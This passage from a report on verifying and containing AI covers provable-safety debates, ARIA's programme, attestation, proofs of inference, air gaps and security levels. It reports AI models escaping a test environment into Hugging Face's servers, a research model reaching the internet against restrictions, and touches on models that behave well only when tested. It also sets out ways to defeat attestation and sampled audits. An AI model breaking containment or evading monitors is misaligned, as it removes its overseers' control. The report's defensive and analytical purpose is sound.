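Omohundro replies that every engineering discipline already has precise models of its domain, that physicists know the fundamental laws governing everyday matter, and that engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify instead of trying to verify whatever exists. The last point is the strongest. It works for locks, chips and valves, because engineers choose their shape and materials, but not for human bodies, which nobody designed to be verifiable. Knowing the fundamental laws doesn't help much with bodies either, since nobody can calculate the course of an infection from particle physics.

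Even a correct proof can go out of date. Dickson asks how a machine's owner would know that it is the one described in the proof. Parts wear out, technicians replace them, and someone may have added a hidden component before delivery, so the proof would have to come with continual physical inspection. Ammann's plan lists a version of this as an open problem, because a regulator who didn't do the verification needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. It also proposes monitors that compare sensor readings with the model's predictions. In the car, a monitor might detect that the brakes now achieve only 4 instead of 5 and signal the gatekeeper to leave more room, but it would be less help with a brake line that is about to snap.

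Hatfield-Dodds also expects verified software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so the danger would remain in those tasks. Building only tools that answer questions and never act would not help either. Someone could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending each answer to a robot.

Omohundro answers that an AI which can't supply a proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". This is a reasonable rule for a regulator to adopt, but it implies that the market won't adopt it on its own. In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro expect demand for provable safety to come after a disaster, such as an AI-powered attack that brings down a power grid. They want verified designs ready by then, and expect AI to do most of the work.

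Their forecast has been about half right so far. They imagined AI generating proved software on a large scale from 2025, and Anthropic and Theorem have since used AI to write proofs about existing open-source libraries. They also imagined AI redesigning chips and governments signing treaties that hardware would enforce. Those depend on factories and politics as well as on finding proofs.

### The bet on an unpickable lock

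Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of useful projects includes a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet against it. A lock is about as easy as a physical test could be, because it is small, involves no biology, and lets the designer choose every part. In an ordinary lock, the same parts sense the shape of the key and test whether it is right, and lockpickers exploit this. Omohundro suggested keeping the two functions physically apart, so that the part a lockpicker can reach contains no information about the correct key.

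Omohundro declined to bet, but Goldhaber accepted and put up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified lock design that rules out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three copies of the lock exist. Otherwise, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock, and Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys.

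The bet was still open in July 2026, and its first deadline is the end of December. Goldhaber has already put the chance of winning below 10%, without conceding, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. (At those stakes, Goldhaber breaks even at about 9%.)

If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built a lock, that will be weak evidence that a proof is impossible and better evidence that people put little effort into physical proofs, even when AI has made software proofs easy to produce. The terms of the bet have also been hard to specify. People in the discussion asked whether a "pick" includes a custom-built device, such as an electronic key that can change the depth of its own cuts, and the parties left any disputes to an arbiter.

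### What became of Britain's gatekeeper programme

The largest public attempt to build a gatekeeper began in Britain in 2024. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the government, gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million and put David Dalrymple in charge. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* describes the original goal as a gatekeeper AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with the sort of safety guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

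ARIA planned to pay for the theory and tools, give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning, and then test the results in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were working on the applications. Success was supposed to help persuade the world that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

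The machine-learning part ended first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop. Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough to select.

ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications, although the existing projects could finish. One of them is studying supply chains for medicines. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

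Ammann's plan of May 2026 confirms that the £18 million has gone into tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient to AI-enabled attacks, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, which share £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals, which Innovate UK's *ARIA* summarises, pairs the builders with a "red team" that uses AI tools to attack their products.

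None of this refutes the idea of guaranteed safe AI. ARIA changed its plans because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, and it reported no failed attempt to build a gatekeeper. The theory teams are still working on world models, probabilistic specifications and certificates, and Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. But the programme ends in 2027, which leaves little time to show that a gatekeeper works on a real power grid.

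One of ARIA's reasons is a bigger problem for the original aim than the missing demonstration. The plan had assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, so a gatekeeper could offer its benefits more safely than a general chat service. ARIA now considers that assumption false. A gatekeeper cannot protect anyone from people who use an equally capable AI without one, so verified machines would have to withstand attacks from unverified AI as well as control the AI behind the gatekeeper.

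## Secure hardware and verifiable computing

A proof about a containment layer gives no protection if the machine runs a different program. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem about xv6, for example, applies to one string of bytes, and someone outside the data centre can't see which bytes a processor is executing. They need evidence that the approved program ran and that no other program did. Secure hardware can supply a signed record of what a machine loaded. Verifiable computing lets them check the result of a computation without trusting the machine that produced it.

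### From the root of trust to a signed report

Both rely on hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits, usually 256 of them. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string, so it serves as a fingerprint of the file.

The record begins at the root of trust, the hardware component whose correctness all later security checks on the machine assume. It typically consists of a little code fixed in the chip at the factory and a secret key that never leaves the chip. The machine then goes through a "measured boot", after which an outsider can question it:

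1. The root of trust hashes the firmware (the low-level software that sets up the hardware), records the hash and starts the firmware.
2. The firmware does the same for the operating system, which does the same for the containment layer and the file of model weights.
3. The outsider sends the machine a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs this number together with the record, using its secret key.
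5. The outsider checks the signature with a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, and compares the record with the one that the approved software would produce.

The signed report is called a remote attestation. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old report. The record sits in a register that programs can change only by replacing its value *R* with hash(*R*, *m*), where *m* is the hash of the next program, so the final value depends on every program in the sequence.

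Suppose an attacker installs an operating system that records false hashes for everything it loads. The firmware has already recorded the altered operating system's hash before starting it, and nothing can remove that hash from the register, so the final value won't match the expected one. This reasoning applies to every program except the root of trust, because nothing runs before it to measure it.

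An attestation also shows only what the machine loaded. If an AI exploits a bug an hour later to take control of the operating system, the register still holds the approved value. Attestation is therefore most valuable for software with a proof that no input can take control of it. For xv6, anyone could hash the exact bytes the theorem covers and look for that hash in the record.

Attestation can also control whether a machine can run a model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a design that Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published in June 2025. A separate security chip measures every stage of the boot, and a key server releases keys only if the measurements match. If those keys decrypt the model's weights, an altered machine can't run the model. Anthropic and Pattern Labs called the design "just a sketch". Customers of AI services usually get a log that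 the provider keeps, which is much weaker evidence. noze notes that on Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out AI models, the log of requests is off unless the customer turns it on.

### Enclaves on processors and GPUs

An enclave is a protected part of a machine that the operating system and the machine's administrators can't read. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to main memory, and attests to the program inside by providing signed evidence of what was loaded. Intel and AMD sell server processors that can protect a whole virtual machine this way. Nvidia's H100 and later GPUs extend the protection to AI by encrypting data that travels between the processor and the GPU, and by blocking other programs from the GPU memory in use. A hospital could then confirm which model is reading its patients' records, and a developer could rent chips without revealing a model's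 weights to the chips' owner.

This holds only if the chip has no exploitable flaw, the manufacturer guards its signing keys, and nobody can work out secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. It also assumes that no skilled attacker has physical access. noze points out that Nvidia's white paper on the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats the product defends against.

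The exclusion of physical attacks became a practical problem in 2025, when academic teams published three such attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used cheap equipment and between them defeated enclaves on Intel and AMD servers. In some cases the researchers obtained the keys that sign attestations, and anyone with such a key can produce a valid report for a program that never ran. The chipmakers replied, correctly, that they had never promised their products would resist physical attacks, but this didn't help anyone who had relied on them for that protection.

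How much this matters depends on who owns the machine. A developer worried about distant thieves can put guards on the building. But if one country wants to check what another is doing in its data centres, the suspected attacker owns the machines and can take as long as it likes to attack them.

Enclaves also do little to confine an AI, because they protect the program inside from the rest of the machine, not the machine from the program. An AI in an enclave can still use any connection the enclave has. The encryption that hides the AI from thieves also hides it from monitoring software elsewhere on the machine. The containment layer and any monitor therefore have to run in an enclave too, and appear in its attestation.

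### Enclosures that erase their keys

Physical attacks are harder if opening the machine destroys its secrets. Banks have used small devices of this kind for decades. IBM's 4758, a security card from the late 1990s, kept its keys in battery-powered memory inside a mesh of fine conductors. Cutting the mesh broke a circuit and erased the keys, and other sensors detected unusual temperatures, voltages and radiation. An attacker who opened the card would be left with hardware that could no longer sign anything.

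The protection depends on the sensors detecting every possible way in, on the keys being erased before anyone can read them, and on the software being secure. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at the University of Cambridge extracted keys from a 4758 without opening it, by exploiting a flaw in the commands that IBM's banking software accepted.

Nobody can look inside a sealed enclosure without destroying its keys, so a buyer who distrusts the maker has to inspect devices before they are sealed, or open a sample and discard it. If 20 devices in a batch of 100 contain a hidden component, opening ten at random will reveal at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only one device does, the chance is 10%. An AI data centre is much harder to seal than a card because it needs cables, cooling pipes and technicians to replace broken parts.

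Experts still regard secure hardware for AI as work for the future. In the ranking by Gekker and colleagues, using enclaves to protect AI systems came fourth in importance, and developing a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights came eighth. Omohundro's provable contracts would need similar hardware in every DNA synthesiser.

### An AI finds a flaw in a root of trust

The root of trust can be faulty even if no one has tampered with the hardware. Caliptra is a root-of-trust design that chipmakers can build into data-centre chips, where it measures the firmware and starts the chain of records. NCC Group (2023) audited it for Microsoft over two months. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) reported a flaw in Caliptra's firmware update process that could have let the root of trust run unverified firmware. According to Help Net Security, the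 flaw had been patched by the time the report came out.

Such a flaw matters more than an ordinary bug because every later check relies on this component. If unverified firmware gains control of a root of trust, it can record the hashes an outsider expects, whatever the machine then loads, and the outsider would receive this false record with a valid signature.

Claude found the flaw by reading the source code, without any special analysis tool. Defenders can use the same ability to check a chip before they ship it, but attackers can also use it afterwards. A formal proof would be better than a search for bugs if its specification covered firmware updates. Even if the chip design were fully verified, the buyer would still have to trust the factory to build that design and add nothing to it.

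### Checks proposed for AI chips

Attestation works when a machine's owner wants to be believed. Some researchers have proposed several ways for AI chips to supply evidence about owners who might prefer to hide something.

Secure hardware can be used to check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. The check fails if someone extracts the signing key from the chip, because another device near the server could then answer. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed location checks on exported AI chips. By the end of that year, Nvidia had built software of this kind that customers could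 choose to install.

Another proposal, the "fixed set", would let a chip exchange data quickly with a small group of partners and only slowly with all others. A group could run a finished model, but the chips' owner could not combine thousands of groups to train a new one. The restriction would become less effective if developers learned to train models over slow connections.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out a way to check training runs. Each chip occasionally saves a hash of the weights it is working on, and the developer keeps a full record of every training run. An inspector picks some chips and asks where each saved hash fits into the record, then repeats short stretches of training to confirm that the record is genuine. If a secret run uses 1% of the chips, an inspector who picks 300 at random has a 95% chance of including at least one of those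 chips. The inspector must know about all the chips, however, so the method would miss a run in a secret warehouse.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that countries could not yet verify an agreement on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small sites and that armies and intelligence agencies use the same AI. In one of their schemes, data centres contain special-purpose verification hardware, and countries run confidential computations in a separate, shared data centre that all of them have checked. Suspicious governments should find it easier to examine a simple device beside the chips than a feature inside a GPU with billions of transistors, but somebody still has to design, build and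 install the device. Even after the five years, rules for mobile systems such as weapons would remain very hard to verify.

### Checking a product of matrices without repeating the work

Mathematics can replace some of this trust in hardware. Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose an untrusted machine receives two tables *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, and returns a table *C* that it claims is their product. Recomputing *AB* by the ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper check in the 1970s:

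1. After receiving *C*, pick a list *r* of *n* random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance.
2. Compute *Br*, then *A*(*Br*).
3. Compute *Cr* and compare it with *A*(*Br*).

If *C* is correct, the two results always agree. For an example of an error, let

*A* = (1 2; 3 4), *B* = (5 6; 7 8), *C* = (19 22; 43 51),

where a semicolon starts a new row. The last entry of *C* should be 50. With *r* = (0, 1), *Br* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50), but *Cr* is (22, 51), so the check catches the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the check misses it. It also catches the error with (1, 1) and misses it with (0, 0), so the chance of missing it is one half.

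The chance of missing an error is at most one half, however cleverly someone chooses the error. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry *d* in some column *j*. The check misses the error only if *Dr* is zero in every row, including the row that contains *d*. With the other bits of *r* fixed, changing the *j*th bit from 0 to 1 changes that row's total by *d*, so the total can be zero for at most one of the bit's two values.

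Each round multiplies a table by a list three times, which takes about 3*n*² operations, *n*/3 times fewer than multiplying the tables. For *n* = 4,096, a realistic size for a language model, that is about 1,365 times fewer. Twenty rounds with fresh random bits have at most a 1/2²⁰ chance of missing an error, which is less than one in a million, and still take about 68 times fewer operations than repeating the multiplication.

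The machine must commit to *C* before it receives *r*. Otherwise, it could introduce errors that cancel out. The numbers must also be exact, because rounding would make even honest results differ slightly. A checker could allow small differences, but a cheat could then hide changes that small.

Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh combined Freivalds' test with an enclave in *Slalom* (2018). The enclave sends the matrix multiplications to a fast, untrusted GPU, checks the results with the test and does the remaining steps itself. On image classifiers, this was 6 to 20 times faster than doing everything inside the enclave. The checker still has to see the weights and all the intermediate matrices, which a company with a secret model won't give its customers.

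### Proving that a model produced a reply

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the statement is that a particular set of weights, run on this prompt, gives this reply. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a recent system for proving such statements, though its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge. The main steps are similar in other systems:

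1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them so that the provider can't later switch to others.
2. The provider rewrites the model in whole-number arithmetic, so that each input has exactly one correct output.
3. The provider runs the model and commits to every intermediate value.
4. A set of equations expresses what it means for each value to follow correctly from earlier ones. For operations that don't fit into simple equations, the proof shows that each result appears in a fixed table.
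5. Random numbers that the provider couldn't predict combine all the equations into a claim about one enormous sum.
6. The provider proves this claim, opening a few committed values for the checker to inspect.

The last two steps rely on the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about a single value. Take the formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*, and suppose the provider claims that its values for *x* and *y* each equal to 0 or 1 add up to 9 (0 + 1 + 2 + 6). The provider first adds the formula's values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, leaving *x* as a variable, and sends the result, 5*x* + 2. The checker confirms that the values of this new formula at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 2 + 7 = 9, then picks a random value for *x*, say 10, where it gives 52. The provider now has to show that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 52, and sends the formula 10 + 32*y*. The checker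 confirms that 10 + 42 = 52 and picks a random *y*, say 5, where the formula gives 170. The checker computes *g*(10, 5) directly, also gets 170, and accepts the claim.

If the provider had falsely claimed that the sum was 10, it would have had to send a wrong formula in the first round. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random *x* almost certainly leaves the provider with another false claim, and the last one fails the final check. Each round halves the number of terms, so 30 rounds are enough for a sum of about a billion terms. In practice the provider derives the random numbers from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, instead of waiting for a checker to send them. It can't control the hash's output.

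Proof systems usually calculate with remainders, which could let a cheat pass off false arithmetic as correct. For example, 3 × 4 = 5 is true if only the remainder after division by 7 counts. Sable uses remainders after division by a prime of about two billion, and intermediate values in a language model can come close to that. It therefore also has to prove that every quantity stays small enough for the equation to hold for ordinary whole numbers.

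Solberg found that, on ordinary text, Sable's whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on the most likely next token only 86.3% of the time. For two newer models, the whole-number versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics. A customer who wants the proof must therefore accept a slightly different model, and someone has to repeat any safety tests on that version.

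### What the proofs cost in late 2026

A few years ago such proofs were practical only for small networks. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) credits zkLLM, from 2024, as the first system to prove a reply from a model with 13 billion parameters. The next two years brought much larger models and lower overheads, on different machines and with different things proved:

| System | Model | Tokens covered | Proving time |
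|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | under 15 minutes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 size | 64 | 148 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 16,384 | 398 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion used per token | 1,024 | about 9 seconds, averaged over a batch of 24 |

The zkGPT figure comes from *zkComposer* (2026), which measured it on a machine with 192 processor cores. The same machine generated the 64 tokens in less than a tenth of a second, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long as generating them. For Sable, the ratio is 41 to 50 on a single GPU, and proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

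FlashProve, the prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, covers a model more than ten times larger, and its proofs hide the weights. But according to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only the one token that follows a passage of 1,024 tokens. An option checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices a model makes when it picks among likely words, and can't distinguish a reply that the provider cut short from one that ended naturally. Sable checks the random choices and detects replies that were cut short, but its proofs are over 100 megabytes and each one leaks a little information. An observer could reconstruct a secret model after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable is suitable for models whose weights are already public.

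*Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered proofs of this kind, and put their cost at "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability". An overhead of 41 to 50 times is still prohibitive for a company that proves every reply, but proving one reply in 50 would roughly double its computing costs, which some customers with a lot at stake might pay for. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports checking a proof in about 10 milliseconds, but that figure is for a small reference circuit with 64 rows, not a working language model.

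Proofs of training are further behind. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Training a large model from scratch takes many steps, each on far more data. The results in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) are somewhat encouraging, because proving time grew only 8.3-fold, from 16 to 131 seconds, when the model became 104 times larger. But those times are for a test passage of 512 tokens, a tiny part of a training run.

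### Re-running and sampling

The simplest alternative is for an auditor who has the weights to run the model again. This takes no more computing time than the original run, and usually less, because the auditor already has the whole reply and can process its tokens together instead of generating them one by one. The provider must be willing to share the weights with the auditor.

Checking a computation by rerunning it requires both runs to give the same result, which ordinary computer arithmetic doesn't guarantee. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on the chip and how many requests it handles at once. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but if one changes a single token, everything after it can change too. A method called TOPLOC allows for these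 differences by comparing fingerprints of the model's internal activity and accepting close matches. It should catch a provider who substitutes a cheaper model, but an adversary can look for changes small enough to pass.

When two parties run exactly the same computation and get different results, a referee can resolve the dispute while doing little computation itself. The referee asks both for their results at the halfway point. If these match, the error came later, and if they differ, it came earlier, so each question halves the part in dispute. For a computation of a billion steps, about 30 questions narrow the dispute to a single step, which the referee reruns. This works if at least one party is honest and willing to challenge a wrong result.

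A provider can also commit to every layer's output and then prove only a few layers that the checker picks at random. *PrivaDE* (2025) describes such an audit with a detection rate that the user can set, for example between 80% and 95%. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested the idea on models up to Llama 2 70B, but ran the test only once at that size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) opens only the values along a path of neurons through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds and the provider needs hardly any extra time, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a model with 7 billion parameters.

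Such audits catch repeated cheating much more reliably than a single altered reply. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers. If a provider alters one of them and the checker samples eight at random, the chance of catching the change is 10%. A provider who does this for 100 replies to save money will almost certainly be caught, because the chance of escaping every time is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. But if one altered reply is enough to do serious damage, it has a 90% chance of going undetected. To catch one altered layer in one reply 95% of the time, the checker would have to sample 76 of the 80 layers, which is almost as much work as proving all of them.

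The choice of layers also has to be unpredictable. If it comes from a hash of the provider's commitments, a dishonest provider can keep making harmless changes to them until the sample misses the altered layer. Against an audit with a 90% detection rate, this takes ten attempts on average. A beacon, which is a public source of random numbers released only after the provider has committed, prevents this. The main experiments in *Seal, Then Sample* did not use a beacon.

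None of these methods shows that *only* the approved program ran. A proof covers only the computation it comes with, so a provider can prove every reply it delivers and use the rest of its chips for something else. Ruling out secret work requires a count of the chips and evidence of what each one was doing, which again depends on hardware and inspectors. It also requires knowing that each machine's network is isolated, so that it can't send results out by another route.

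### AI and the cryptography underneath

Attestations, enclaves and proofs of inference all depend on certain mathematical problems being too hard for anyone to solve. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so correcting a program won't remove them. The companies reported them to the US government and are not publishing their methods.

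The statement doesn't name any algorithm. Most current attestations carry signatures based on elliptic curves, and nobody without the details can tell whether those are affected. If they were, an attacker could forge a chip's report, or sign malicious firmware that the chip would accept as genuine. OpenAI and Anthropic say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, and nothing in their announcement indicates that anyone has forged an attestation.

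They also state that the findings don't affect the "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards institute NIST adopted to withstand future quantum computers. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, relies entirely on hash functions, so the weaknesses presumably leave the major hash functions intact. Measured boot relies on those functions, and Sable and FlashProve also build their commitments from hashes, though from a different family. zkLLM and *Seal, Then Sample* use elliptic curves and would be more exposed if it turned out that the unnamed weaknesses are in elliptic-curve cryptography.

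Hardware is slower to repair than software. On December 2, the National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive US systems to move faster to the new post-quantum standards. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* reports that the mechanisms that verify firmware and establish trust in a device can be difficult or impossible to replace after installation. In the extreme case, the root of trust is fixed in the chip at the factory, and the owner may have to buy a new chip. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency advises isolating and monitoring systems that can't be fixed at once. AI chips may stay in use for years, so anyone now designing checks for them should include a way to change the signature scheme. That update process should be well protected, since Caliptra's flaw was in an update process.

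Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that an unreleased Claude model found a new approach to part of the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the company is now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run, although the method doesn't break either standard in practice. Christopher Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, pointed out that Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves.

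Cryptographers trust that a problem is hard when many capable people have tried to solve it and failed. Those failures are weaker evidence that the problem would defeat an AI better at mathematics than those people, and the secure hardware would have to contain such an AI. Hash functions are probably the safest foundation, because they have little mathematical structure to exploit. A designer could also require two signatures that rely on different problems, so that a forger would have to solve both.

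### The approved model may still be dangerous

A cryptographic commitment fixes a model's weights but doesn't show how the model behaves. A proof that the model produced a certain reply is just as valid if the model contains a hidden trigger and the reply contains instructions for sabotage.

Evidence of what ran is still useful because it links other evidence to a particular machine. A developer could submit one model for safety tests and give customers another, and an attestation or a proof of inference would expose the switch. If a theorem shows that a containment layer blocks every deletion, an attestation that the machine loaded that layer turns the theorem into a guarantee about the machine. No such theorem exists for the model itself, so an attestation can only link the machine to test results and partial inspections. An attestation also cannot expose a model that behaves well only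 when tested, because its weights are the same in testing and in use.

Proofs of training could rule out one danger, the backdoor that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hid from full inspection, by confirming that training used random numbers the buyer had supplied. Such a proof costs a thousand times as much as the training itself, so nobody will produce one for a large model soon. It would also show only that the developer followed an agreed procedure, and ordinary training with honest random numbers can still produce a model that pursues goals its developers never intended.

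## What an air gap requires

Even if nobody can rule out that a model has dangerous goals, its operators can limit what it can reach. The oldest way is an air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside world. A firewall is weaker because it keeps the connection and only filters the traffic, so a mistake in its rules can let through traffic that should be blocked.

Erik Vaughan drew this distinction in a talk described in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test environment was not air-gapped, because only a software setting on a shared cloud machine had kept the models off the internet. Attackers have also breached properly isolated machines, so an air gap reduces the risk but does not remove it.

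A data centre with no network connection still draws electricity. Developers bring in training data and software updates, users send questions and want answers, and technicians come in to replace broken parts. Each of these exchanges with the outside needs its own controls, and every control depends on an assumption.

### Controlling what crosses the gap

A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. One design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so no software can reverse it. Vaughan points out that the US nuclear regulator requires either a diode or an air gap between a reactor's safety systems and outside communications. A diode lets engineers receive readings from those systems without letting any commands in.

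An AI that answers questions needs traffic in both directions. Designers can use one diode for questions and another for answers, which forces each through a single point where they can check it. This assumes that there is no other path, and a diode doesn't filter the content it carries. A diode suits the reactor because it blocks traffic in the dangerous direction. With a hostile AI, the answers are the dangerous traffic, and blocking them would make the AI useless.

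Training data and updates can come in on removable drives. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, requires all outside data to wait in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it. People then review what the software flags. This assumes that the software can recognise harmful content, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best available defences are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, who might plant text in training data to corrupt a model. Updates are easier to control because a machine can reject any program without a valid signature, although this assumes that whoever signed the program knew what it did.

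Computers also give off radio waves, and their power use varies with the work they do, so both could reveal information. The draft therefore requires radio shielding, equipment that smooths the power supply, and a ban on wireless devices. These measures depend on the designers having thought of every physical effect that matters, and on the shielding surviving years of repairs.

The draft requires background checks for staff, double-doored entrances and at least two authorised people in the protected rooms at all times. The two-person rule assumes that the two people fail independently. If each has a one in 100 chance of doing something disastrous, the chance that both do is then one in 10,000. But if both read the same persuasive message from an AI, they may well make the same mistake, and the chance could rise to nearly one in 100. Guards also can't search what people remember, and according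 to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), people can pass on some valuable techniques in a brief conversation.

### The strictest security level

In a report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024) defined five security levels by the attackers a system could withstand. A system at level 1 could withstand amateurs, and one at level 3 could withstand criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A system at level 5, or SL5, could withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

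At SL5, RAND would keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. It also calls for eight independent layers of security, supervision of everyone who enters, and formal verification of key hardware. Staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

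Both RAND and the draft standard call for a hardware cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Llama 4 Maverick's 400 billion parameters take up about 400 gigabytes at one byte each. Copying them through a link capped at one megabit per second would take 37 days. Making the copy take ten years would require a cap of about 1,270 bytes per second. Even that link could carry about 200 English words every second, some 50 times faster than most people read. A cap can therefore stop the theft of a large model, but it does little to stop a model from sending out a harmful message.

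No laboratory is known to meet SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Their draft drew on advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it.

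RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower task. It concludes that a data centre that only runs finished models could be built to this level now with proven technology, using diodes and formally verified protocols. Its software would be fixed, and connections and physical access would be severely limited, so RAND recommends such centres for uses like national security and emergency response. Training is harder to isolate because researchers keep changing the code and often spread the work over several sites. The draft standard allows encrypted links between sites in an air-gapped network, but leaves open whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state.

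RAND designed the five levels to stop people from stealing a model. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat and expect many of the same defences to help, but their draft has no measures specific to that threat. Vaughan advises power grids and waterworks to keep AI out of the isolated network altogether, because an air gap protects against AI on the outside. That advice doesn't help when the AI itself has to be isolated.

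### OpenAI's containment in 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cut back the connections its models might use to reach the internet during training, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. On September 20, a research model trying to identify someone from a blog gained limited internet access and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

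OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and an outer perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The models practise browsing in an "offline world" of saved web pages. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to reach the internet, break through the barriers or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

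This is much stricter than OpenAI's earlier practice, but it isn't an air gap, because Exame reports that the infrastructure keeps the connections it needs to operate. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's testing agents found flaws in almost every service it had kept connected, and that these flaws gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since fixed flaws and tightened its network restrictions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it said the agents it assembled during the pause had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

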